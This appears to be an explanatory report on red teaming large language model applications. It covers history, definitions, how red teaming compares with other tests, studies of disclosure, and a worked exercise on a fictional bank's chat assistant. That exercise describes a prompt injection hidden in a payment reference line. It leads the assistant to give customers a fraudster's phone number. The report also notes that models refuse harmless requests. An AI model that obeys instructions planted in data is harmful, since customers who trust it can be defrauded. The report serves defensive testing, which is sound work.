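# Red teaming of large language model applications: what it is, what it is for, and what unsafe outputs cost the organisations that deploy them

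## What red teaming of a language model application is, and how it differs from ordinary testing

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner to find weaknesses in time to fix them. It began in military exercises and spread to computer security. Since late 2022 it has become a common way to examine products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The red team tries to obtain unsafe outputs, meaning responses or actions that harm someone, break a law or violate the policy of the organisation offering the product. Advocates usually justify the expense by arguing that red teaming finds failures that other tests miss, and that unsafe outputs lose organisations money, damage their reputations and get them into trouble with regulators.

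Responsibility for these products often falls on both the provider, which develops the model or system, and the deployer, which offers it to users or uses it in its own business. A retailer with a chatbot on its website is typically the deployer of a model that another company trained.

### The parts of an LLM application

Take a fictional bank whose mobile app includes a customer assistant. The language model at its centre comes from a provider. Around it the bank has built several other things:

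- standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, which customers do not see;
- a store of help pages and fee tables;
- a tool that looks up the balance and recent transactions of the customer who has logged in;
- filters that check messages on the way in and on the way out;
- the chat window itself.

An LLM application consists of a language model and the software around it. In a customer support application, for example, the software combines the customer's question with standing instructions and any relevant help pages, then sends the combined text to the model. The model generates a continuation. If the continuation contains a request for an account lookup, the software performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A filter then checks the answer before the customer sees it.

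Instructions from the bank, questions from the customer and data from elsewhere therefore all reach the model as text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, reports that models often struggle to tell system instructions from user data. Much of what red teamers look for results from this weakness. Many safeguards, the measures meant to prevent unsafe outputs, also exist because of it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its text and limiting what its tools can do.

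### Why the same question can get two answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

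*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose the next token can only be one that opens a refusal (score 2) or one that opens a compliant answer (score 1). For the same model and the same request, the probability of a refusal is about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most likely token. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) still found high unreliability at that setting, because tiny differences compound over tokens and over turns of a conversation. The paper attributes these differences to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes them mainly to server traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and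 the results shift slightly as the batch size changes with the load. If that is right, a customer's answer could change with how many other people are using the service.

The shifts matter more when the model's choice was close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and processors and found negligible variation for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A single test is therefore least informative when a request leaves the model nearly balanced between refusing and complying.

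A single pass is weak evidence that an application is safe. Suppose a particular message makes the bank's assistant reveal something it should not in one attempt out of a hundred. A tester who sends it once will see a pass 99% of the time. A hundred independent attempts still have a 37% chance of showing nothing wrong, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, therefore recommends that testers report how often a failure recurs, rather than a single pass or fail. These figures also apply to only one wording of the message and one version of the application. Developers revise the standing instructions and providers replace models. Nobody can predict the effect of such changes, so the tests have to be run again, as Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* advises.

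### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

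Computer security adopted the idea of a friendly opponent. Majumdar and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems in the 1980s, and that "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s for organisations that hired them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up red units with a wider brief, to challenge assumptions their colleagues shared. The term kept a narrower meaning in computer security. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) cites the US standards agency NIST, which defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack".

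According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, and the team first looked for conventional security flaws and inputs that fool image classifiers and similar models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let people who couldn't program attack a model using ordinary language, and people began posting their successes on social media. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, where thousands signed up to test eight language models. Participants tried, for example, to make a model give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

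### What the term covers

Two months later, the US government defined AI red-teaming in section 3(d) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and with the developers. According to the order, this work is "most often" done by dedicated teams that use adversarial methods to look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but the definition is still a useful reference because much of the debate started from it.

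The definition is very broad and, read literally, would cover nearly any organised search for faults. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, pointed out that it is not limited to security and does not strictly require anyone to attack anything. Feffer and colleagues called this level of description "strikingly vague" and also found that published programmes differ in purpose. The definition leaves open which risks a team should pursue, who should be on the team, what should happen to the findings, and whether red teaming is enough on its own.

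Writing after the DEF CON event, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had the opposite worry, that "red teaming" had narrowed to mean typing prompts into chatbots. Such prompting resembles stress testing of software more than an emulated attack, and it leaves out AI systems that do not take text. It also draws attention towards bad language and away from theft, such as an attacker copying the model or extracting data through a connected plug-in. CSET saw value in prompting exercises as public education, but worried that a company could declare a model "red-teamed" without having shown it to be both safe and secure.

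A third account, NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, starts from what people do. It lists five characteristics of red teaming: it seeks limits, is never malicious, is manual, depends on a team, and calls for an "alchemist mindset", meaning a willingness to try things without a theory of why they work. The list comes from *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), which is based on 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The interviewees included security professionals, academics, artists and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Only four of them called what they did "red teaming", while six called it "prompt engineering". The researchers settled on "red teaming" during their analysis.

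That origin affects how far the list can be relied on. "Manual" is there partly because Inie and colleagues were interested in people who craft prompts by hand, though they acknowledged that automated attacks existed. NVIDIA itself distributes garak, a tool that automatically checks models for more than 120 categories of vulnerability. "Never malicious" is based on what the interviewees said about themselves, as the researchers concede, but it is useful in a definition because it separates a red team from the attackers it imitates.

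From here on, red teaming means a structured effort to make a system fail by acting as an adversary or a difficult user, so that the failures can be fixed. The word "structured" comes from the executive order and excludes idle tinkering. The adversary comes from the security tradition. The definition includes difficult users because Microsoft's teams also play people with no bad intent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content that an ordinary user triggers by accident probably worse than the same content extracted by an attacker. The work does not have to be manual. This definition is not official. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC are preparing a technical specification on red teaming AI, with its own terminology, which the German standards institute DIN still listed as a work item in its *Artificial intelligence* project entry in August 2026.

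Majumdar and colleagues would define red teaming even more broadly. They think it should begin before a system is built, by asking whether the product needs AI at all, and should examine the organisation's incentives as well as its software. It is sensible for a bank to ask that question before it commissions an assistant, but red teaming this broad is hard to distinguish from good management. Most of the available evidence concerns attempts to break systems that have already been built.

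### Safety, security and the whole application

A safety failure harms people through what the application says or does, such as encouraging self-harm or producing hate speech. A security failure lets someone get past the protections on data or systems, for example to obtain a customer's transactions. The two call for different expertise. NVIDIA assigns security red teaming to people with a security background and expects content red teaming to need support from ethics or legal staff. Its examples of content failures include a chatbot making promises on its owner's behalf, which matters to any organisation that deploys one.

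Conventional security flaws also tend to be easier to establish than harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and simple to rate for severity. A team may not know why a prompt produced a harmful answer or how often it would do so again, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. A total that includes both kinds therefore combines quite different findings.

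A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the application reads, which the model follows as if they came from its user or operator. These instructions can come from a third party who never opens the chat window, so the customer may be the victim.

That possibility hardly arises when a model is tested alone, without documents to read or tools to use. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile because it shows early on what the model can do and how people might misuse it. But the same model can be used in a creative writing aid or a program that summarises patient records, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the medical use carries much greater risk. In one of their operations, a video-processing application used an outdated software component that could have let an attacker with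 a crafted file reach internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this weakness because it was in a separate part of the application.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that AI red teaming should be treated as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. Attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and suitable controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. The paper's comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams suggests that each group seldom does the other's kind of testing. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning or conventional exploitation that security teams use to examine the rest of a system.

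Opponents of merging AI red teaming with security testing argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. The case for joint testing looks stronger for an application that can look up customer accounts, because a failure could lie in the model, in the lookup tool or in the connection between them. The case is weaker for harmful content, because a team that knows how to break into a network has no special competence in judging what an assistant should tell a customer in despair over debt.

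### How red teaming compares with other checks

Besides using a red team, the bank will run functional tests, which check that the application meets its specification, and consult benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored the same way for every system. It may also commission a penetration test, which is an authorised search for exploitable security flaws within an agreed scope, and an audit of its controls. After launch, it will monitor real conversations.

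| Check | Who chooses the inputs? | What counts as failure? | What is the result? | What can it not show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Developers, working from the specification | A departure from the specified answer or action | Pass or fail for each case | Behaviour on requests that nobody specified |
| Benchmark | The benchmark's designers, in advance and for all systems | A wrong or unsafe answer under a common scoring rule | A score for comparing systems | Failures outside the question set or specific to one deployment |
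| Penetration test | Authorised security testers, within the agreed scope | A flaw that gives improper access or control | A list of exploitable flaws | Harmful or false content that involves no break-in |
| Audit | Auditors, who select records and controls to examine | A breach of a stated requirement | A finding on compliance | Dangers that the requirements did not foresee |
| Live monitoring | Real users and real attackers | An event that an alert, reviewer or complaint picks up | A record of problems in actual use | Failures that nobody has yet triggered or noticed |
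| Red teaming | People playing an adversary or difficult user, sometimes through software | Unsafe output, including kinds that nobody listed beforehand | Examples of failures, sometimes with a success rate | That no other failures remain |

A functional tester at the bank logs in as an invented customer with £250 in her account, asks for the balance and checks that the answer is £250. To choose between two providers, the bank compares their models' scores on a benchmark of several hundred harmful requests. The requests don't cover the bank's accounts, fees or lookup tool, because the people who wrote them didn't know about the bank.

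The red teamer begins with a threat model, a statement of who might cause a failure, with what access and resources, and what harm would follow. One entry might concern a fraudster who wants another customer's transactions. The red teamer would test whether a false claim of identity or authority gets the assistant to disclose them, and whether text from an outsider, such as the reference line on an incoming payment, can influence what the assistant does. Another entry might concern an aggrieved customer who wants a promise to refund a charge. A third might concern someone with no ill will who is in financial distress, asks for advice and gets a dangerous answer. The red teamer decides what to try next after each reply, which is not possible with a fixed list of questions.

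Benchmarks are the form of testing most similar to red teaming and most often confused with it. According to NVIDIA, a low score on a security benchmark indicates that a model has weaknesses, but a perfect score does not show that it is secure, because developers can train a model on the public questions or patch it against them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) add in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI assess single, separate exchanges, so they can miss what emerges over a long conversation or in a particular setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already thought of. Benchmarks do allow comparison, which red teaming does poorly because two teams with different skills and different amounts of time will produce different lists of failures from the same application.

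The distinction between red teaming and ordinary testing is less clear when software carries out the attacks. A tool that sends a stored set of old attacks to every new model is in effect running a benchmark, even if its vendor calls it red teaming. If the tool sends each attack many times, the team can also calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. This rate depends on the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. A red teamer who only wants to know whether the behaviour is possible doesn't need a rate, because one success shows that it is.

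Penetration testing also overlaps with red teaming. Feffer and colleagues, drawing on older security literature, write that red teamers model an adversary and map weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers actively look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. At the bank, a penetration tester might bypass the model and examine the lookup tool directly. If the tool returns records that the logged-in customer is not authorised to see, it has failed, even if the model does not repeat them. OWASP's testing guidance applies the same reasoning to document stores. A conventional penetration test has a clear end point, such as a stolen administrator password. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) warns that tests of LLM applications seldom have one, because testers must distinguish a successful attack from the model's normal variation.

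An audit checks whether stated requirements have been met. The bank's auditor might ask whether someone tested the assistant before launch, who approved the results and whether the bank fixed what the testers found, without sending the assistant a message. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because staff who expect their work to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about the part that worries them, which is what a red team most needs to hear about.

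Live monitoring shows how actual customers behave, which tests before launch cannot do. The 2023 executive order included post-deployment monitoring in testing and evaluation, and Majumdar and colleagues, who support red teaming, accept that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. But by the time monitoring alerts the bank to a failure, somebody has usually met it. Schwartz and colleagues therefore pair red teaming with field testing, which observes people using a system in realistic conditions to establish how far the failures found by red teaming occur in regular use. If a red teamer gets the bank's assistant to promise a refund after forty minutes of argument, the promise is possible, but the bank needs the field test and the conversation logs to find out whether any customer would ever obtain one.

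## The objectives of red teaming: what studies of published programmes found

Organisations commission red teams for different reasons, and an exercise that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another. A bank that wants to discover surprising failures in its customer assistant should let testers choose what to try. If it wants to know whether a new filter works, it should have them try to get past the filter. Researchers have tried to establish what organisations wanted from red teaming, and what they got, by analysing published documents such as research papers, company announcements and system cards, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risk profile.

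In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and read the public comments that NIST received when it asked for advice on red-teaming guidelines.

### Six early exercises

The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and, at DEF CON, models from several companies. Feffer and colleagues found the exercises by searching for reports and news stories, and they warn that these cases do not represent the full range of practice.

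The exercises' purposes varied and were often vague. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, but most exercises had a broad target such as "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped that a broad target would lead testers to explore many kinds of risk, but in the exercise on the first Claude, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

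Some organisations used hand-picked experts, some used crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowdworkers and event visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the reports describe six or seven months of red teaming before release. These choices affected the findings. People in a hurry tended not to try complicated attacks, while experts prioritised different risks and explored them in more detail. Where a language model attacked another, the developers used a classifier to recognise offensive replies, and it could recognise only the kinds of offence in its training data.

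Organisations had no common standard for reporting. They published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, two other developers released selected examples, and the rest released none, in some cases because they considered the details too sensitive. No organisation published the complete cost of its exercise, although this information would help others plan their own and would be of little use to an attacker.

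In every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods "seemed to miss". This directly supports the main argument for red teaming, but the comparison was informal. The other methods were mostly toxicity scores, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks, and the study did not match them with red teaming for effort or target.

None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed or made changes, but they often published so little about them that Feffer and colleagues could not tell whether the problems had gone away. The researchers suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants it to go ahead, and that external teams usually lack the power to block one. Cancelled releases may also be missing from the sample because a company that shelves a model after a bad test has little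 reason to publish a report about it.

### What researchers and companies meant by the term

Across the 104 papers, people used the term "red teaming" loosely. In 20 of them, people attacked models by hand. Another 42 combined human work with AI, 14 used an algorithm to search for successful inputs, and 28 targeted a particular part of the system, such as its training process.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the output was harmful. Two-thirds (69) dealt only with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where definitions differ. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which nobody considers acceptable. The researchers think this balance is wrong, partly because efforts to suppress debatable content have led models to refuse harmless requests. Their objection is weaker for a deployer such as a bank, which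 can decide that its assistant must not produce slurs and test against that policy without wider agreement on a definition.

The comments to NIST came from companies, civil society groups, academics and individuals. Google, which has its own AI red team, wrote that "red teaming" was "often used as a catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. Companies and civil society groups both asked for a clearer definition, but they disagreed about the role of external testers. Google wanted external red teaming required only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that many of the vulnerabilities found need not become public. Mozilla and other civil society groups wanted independent testers involved as a check on companies.

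The same research group later reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods to see what organisations tell their testers to do (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026). Instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to several hundred words about a single category of risk, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions defined harm in detail, and others did not define it at all. Two exercises meant to test the same system for the same type of harm could therefore have almost nothing in common.

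To measure how much the instructions mattered, the researchers gave an automated attacker 45 versions of them and kept the attack method the same. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model under attack typically altered them by a factor of about 1.31. These figures may not carry over to human teams, because the attackers were software and a single model judged the results. They still suggest that when an exercise finds few failures, the instructions are part of the reason. The researchers conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its testers were never told to look for.

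### Six objectives

Schwartz and colleagues say red teaming can uncover failures, reveal how people could misuse a system, inform decisions about deployment, and check that existing safeguards work. Published programmes have also produced data for improving models, and organisations cite red teaming to satisfy customers, regulators and the public. The table lists six objectives and shows how each applies to the bank's assistant.

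| Objective | What would count as success? | What does the exercise need? |
|---|---|---|
| Find unknown failures | Testers find a type of failure that was not on the bank's list of risks | Varied testers, broad instructions and time to explore |
| Check that a safeguard works | The bank learns how often, and under what conditions, testers can defeat a particular filter | A narrow target, repeated attempts and a comparison with the filter switched off |
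| Produce data for repairs | Developers get many varied, consistently labelled failures, and the repaired assistant also resists attacks that were not among them | Volume, clear labels and a separate set of attacks for retesting |
| Inform a release decision | The results could change whether or when the bank launches | A threshold set in advance, the version due for launch and a manager with the power to delay it |
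| Meet a standard or contract | The bank can show that qualified people performed each required test | A fixed scope and good records |
| Reassure outsiders | Outsiders can judge how demanding the tests were and what they omitted | Independence and publication |

These objectives can conflict. Anthropic's exercise produced 38,961 attacks that other developers could use to test their own models, but its hurried testers kept going back to easy failures, which made it less useful for finding unknown ones. Paying people to produce many attacks in a short time helps to collect data but hinders the search for unknown failures.

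The type of access a team gets causes a similar conflict. Some expert teams received versions of a model without its safeguards, which is a good way to find out what the model can do but cannot show whether the safeguards work. Contractual tests have the opposite problem to open exploration, because a customer who pays for a fixed list of tests wants the team to finish it, even if the team finds something more worrying partway through.

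A long list of serious failures is a good result for a team looking for unknown problems, but awkward for a company hoping to reassure its customers. If the bank judges a single exercise by both goals, the team has an incentive to search less thoroughly.

The bank also has to make judgements about release that testers cannot make for it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) notes that a red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether adequate mitigations exist. The report may not even establish how serious the behaviour is. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone checks whether it could be used.

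### How much a clean result is worth

A release decision often rests on tests that found nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the bank would accept a dangerous answer in a proportion *p*₀ of conversations about debt, and wants to rule out a higher proportion, *p*₁. If *n* independent test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the odds that the higher rate is the true one are multiplied by

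Λ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If the bank tests that many conversations and the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, so a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about fourteen. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and a clean result barely changes the odds. At these lower rates, the bank would need about 4,600 clean conversations to reduce the odds tenfold. Tests of a practical size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which may be the ones that worry the bank most.

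A skilled red team can do better than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team with a 90% chance of finding a failure if the system is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is acceptably safe. One clean campaign by this team reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against either system, a clean campaign provides no evidence about which one it faced. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a team's clean results are informative. This is hard to apply in practice because the bank would have to estimate both probabilities by trying the team on assistants it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

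### The charge of security theatre

In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues argue that using red teaming as a catch-all response to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater". The term means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

The criticism is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns how companies and officials invoke red teaming in public, and the vague public definitions they rely on. The researchers accept that companies may do effective work privately. They also describe existing evaluations as necessary, though perhaps insufficient, and red teams found real problems in the six cases they studied. They fear that red teaming will become a stamp of approval, letting a company say it tested a model without saying what it found or fixed.

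Their evidence makes it reasonable to fear that the exercises were for show, but does not confirm it. Developers released every model and often said little about repairs. This could be because the exercises were for show, or because developers had fixed the serious problems and kept the details from attackers. Outsiders need more information to tell which happened.

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions that organisations should answer before, during and after an exercise. Many of the questions, such as those about computing resources or the mix of backgrounds on the team, help readers to interpret the results. A smaller number bear directly on whether the exercise was theatre:

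- What level of risk is acceptable, and what would count as success?
- What instructions and access did the testers have?
- Who will see the report, and what is the justification for withholding any of it?
- Who is responsible for the repairs, and how will the organisation check that they work?
- What holds that person to account?

Before testing begins, the bank might write down that it will postpone the launch if anyone obtains another customer's transactions. It might also name the manager who must fix the problem and let an outside reviewer see the retest. An exercise on these terms can change what the bank does. If no possible finding would delay the launch or lead to a repair, the exercise can fairly be called theatre, however skilled the testers are. A bank could still answer the researchers' questions as a formality. The researchers offer the questions as a starting point and leave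 evaluating them to later work.

The usual objection to openness is that it helps attackers. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) takes this concern seriously, and adds that companies fear legal and reputational trouble if readers treat a documented risk as a sign of negligence. It recommends publishing the evaluation methods and the general hazards, but restricting the prompts and the details of how to get around a defence. This addresses the security concern well, because an attacker gains little from knowing a bank's threshold for delaying a launch or the name of the manager responsible for repairs. It does less to address the fear of liability, because a claimant's lawyer would want to read about the general hazards.

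### Looking beyond the model

Majumdar and colleagues make the related criticism that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks, ranks and fixes the problems found, and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. They do not expect the organisation to fix every risk, but they want it to know about the ones it accepts.

They mainly argue that most AI red teaming starts too late and examines too little. They distinguish testing the model from red teaming the whole system, which would continue through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Before the bank's assistant has a working model, the red team could ask whether customers will rely on it too heavily and whether it will admit uncertainty. Later, the team could check whether anyone can tamper with the data, whether a compromised software library could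 get into the product, and what happens to customers when an update fails. Once the assistant is running, the team could examine whether staff have begun to ignore alerts because so many are false. At retirement, old conversations may remain in backups, and customers may assume that the replacement works the same way.

Information should also go both ways between the two levels. If a tester finds that the model obeys instructions hidden in a payment reference, the bank can try to train or filter the behaviour away, but it can also ask whether the assistant needs to read payment references at all. Removing that access is easier at the design stage than in the week before launch, when the bank has already paid for the feature. The difficulty of making late changes may also help explain why none of the six early exercises stopped a release.

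Some company policies lack this kind of feedback. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, gave NVIDIA 10% for its mechanism for using red-team findings. The policy allowed NVIDIA to add hazards found in testing, but only ones it had specified beforehand. The assessors wanted open-ended testing, and a review of related risks whenever a new one was found. The score applies only to the written policy, and NVIDIA's engineers may do more than the policy requires.

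Majumdar and colleagues base their case for life-cycle red teaming largely on arguments from cybersecurity and systems theory. They do not present a trial in which it found more problems or prevented more harm than testing a finished product. They acknowledge that security practices may not transfer well to systems with variable outputs and social effects, that their proposal requires organisations to change how departments work together, and that much of the necessary tooling does not yet exist. A small deployer could find it hard to justify the cost of all seven stages. The early questions about purpose and design are probably the best value, because they require a few meetings and no special software.

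### Whether disclosure has improved

Later studies cover different documents and address different questions from the 2024 study, so the findings cannot be directly compared to measure change over time. The later studies show little sign of general improvement.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, released between October 2023 and February 2025. The reports covered several kinds of evaluation, including red teaming. Most described what the evaluators tested and how, but only seven specified the access or resources that the evaluators had. Only three gave any details about how the organisation selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details mostly concerned people who took part in human comparison tests. None stated what would make the results out of date, which the bank needs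 to know to judge whether a provider's results still apply after an update. Quality also varied within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2, in order of release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies tend to disclose that they carried out risk evaluations, but often give too little detail for anyone else to understand or repeat them. The average transparency score of the developers assessed fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall may come from changes in how the index was compiled. The researchers changed many of the criteria, added new companies and had to collect the information themselves for six developers, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report.

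Developers disclose even less about finished products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are applications that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card about the agent itself. The others had, at best, documents about the underlying model, which leave out the rest of the application.

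Model cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often give a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing a test procedure or any observed failures. The amount disclosed depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a widely used model comes with better safety information.

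### What published documents leave out

A developer that publishes no information about testing may still have run tests, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did. The agent index uses "none found" where its researchers saw no public information and "none" where they confirmed that something was absent. HubSpot, a business software company, disclosed that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test of its agents, but published neither the method nor the results. The index's researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

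Selective publication could make companies' red teaming look better or worse than it is. A company may hide an embarrassing exercise, or it may keep its most thorough work secret because the findings would help attackers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain how they deal with "file-drawer" risks (evaluations that go unreported) and whether they tested earlier versions of a model without publishing the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible compromise for outside assessments. The evaluators would publish a summary of their scope, access, main findings and limitations, and the developer could correct factual errors and request redactions but would not control the text.

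Better summaries would make individual exercises easier to judge, but they would not show how many exercises remain unpublished, so nobody can use these documents to calculate what share of red-teaming exercises find something serious or how often the fixes last. The published record also comes mainly from companies that develop AI models and from academic researchers. None of the six exercises in the 2024 study came from a bank, a retailer or a similar business whose customers use a model developed by someone else.

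## How red teaming is done: company reports and interviews with practitioners

The documents model developers publish reveal little about the daily work of red teaming, such as who the testers are, when they join a project and what happens after they find something. Some of the missing detail comes from a few companies, above all Microsoft, that have described their programmes at length, and from practitioners who have spoken anonymously to outside researchers. The companies know their programmes best but choose what to publish. The practitioners can speak more freely, but each has seen only part of the work in one or two organisations.

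### A worked exercise: the bank's assistant

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people who test generative AI. They found that testers typically guess at the risks, then design tests, run them and propose fixes. The fictional bank's exercise follows the same order but adds record-keeping and retesting.

The bank first writes down the scope. The team will test the version of the assistant due for launch, including its instructions, help pages, lookup tool and filters. They will work on a copy of the system that contains only invented customer data, and they may not test the provider's servers. The bank also writes down whom to call if a tester finds real customer data, and which manager will receive the results.

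Next, the team draws up the threat model. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. One harm that worries the bank is a customer sending money to a fraudster. The assistant cannot make payments, so the team leaves out attacks aimed at unauthorised transfers. But the assistant reads incoming payments, and anybody who sends a customer a penny can write a few words in the reference line. A fraudster might use those words to make the assistant give the customer bad advice.

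The bank chooses two security testers, a debt adviser to judge replies to customers in distress, and a member of its complaints team who speaks Polish, because many of its customers write in Polish. All four start with a login and the chat window, as a customer would. The security testers later receive the standing instructions and the lookup tool's logs, which help them work out why an attack succeeded. The filters stay on throughout because the bank wants to test the product it is going to launch.

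On the third day, one of the security testers sends a small payment to an invented customer, with an instruction hidden in the reference line. When the customer asks about recent payments, the assistant tells him to ring a number that does not belong to the bank. The tester repeats the conversation 50 times, starting afresh each time, and the assistant gives out the false number in 12 of them. She also runs 50 conversations with an ordinary payment reference, and the number never appears, so the hidden instruction is almost certainly the cause.

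She saves every conversation in full, including those where the attack failed. She also records the date, the temperature setting, the versions of the model and the standing instructions, and what the lookup tool returned. Without these details, the developers might be unable to reproduce a failure, and nobody could tell later whether an improvement came from the fix or from a change of model. The records may also matter if a customer sues.

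The team then rates how serious the finding is. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a company-wide scale, the "Bug Bar", which defines categories and severity levels for common AI vulnerabilities and content problems. A smaller organisation can just ask how bad the harm is, how many customers it could reach, how much skill the attacker needs and whether the victim would notice. The bank rates this finding as high, because the attack takes little skill and customers have good reason to trust a number their bank's app gives them.

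Microsoft's scheme for describing a finding covers the system, the actor, the attack, the weakness and the impact. It divides the attack into tactics (the broad stages), techniques (the methods used) and the procedure (the exact steps, so that others can repeat it). The bank adds four rows at the end.

| Field | Entry in the bank's report |
|---|---|
| System | Customer assistant, launch version, filters on |
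| Actor | A fraudster who knows the customer's account number but cannot log in |
| Tactic and technique | Influence the assistant through data that it reads; prompt injection |
| Procedure | A small payment carries an instruction in its reference line, and the customer then asks about recent payments (exact wording in a restricted file) |
| Weakness | The model follows instructions in payment references, and the output filter does not check telephone numbers |
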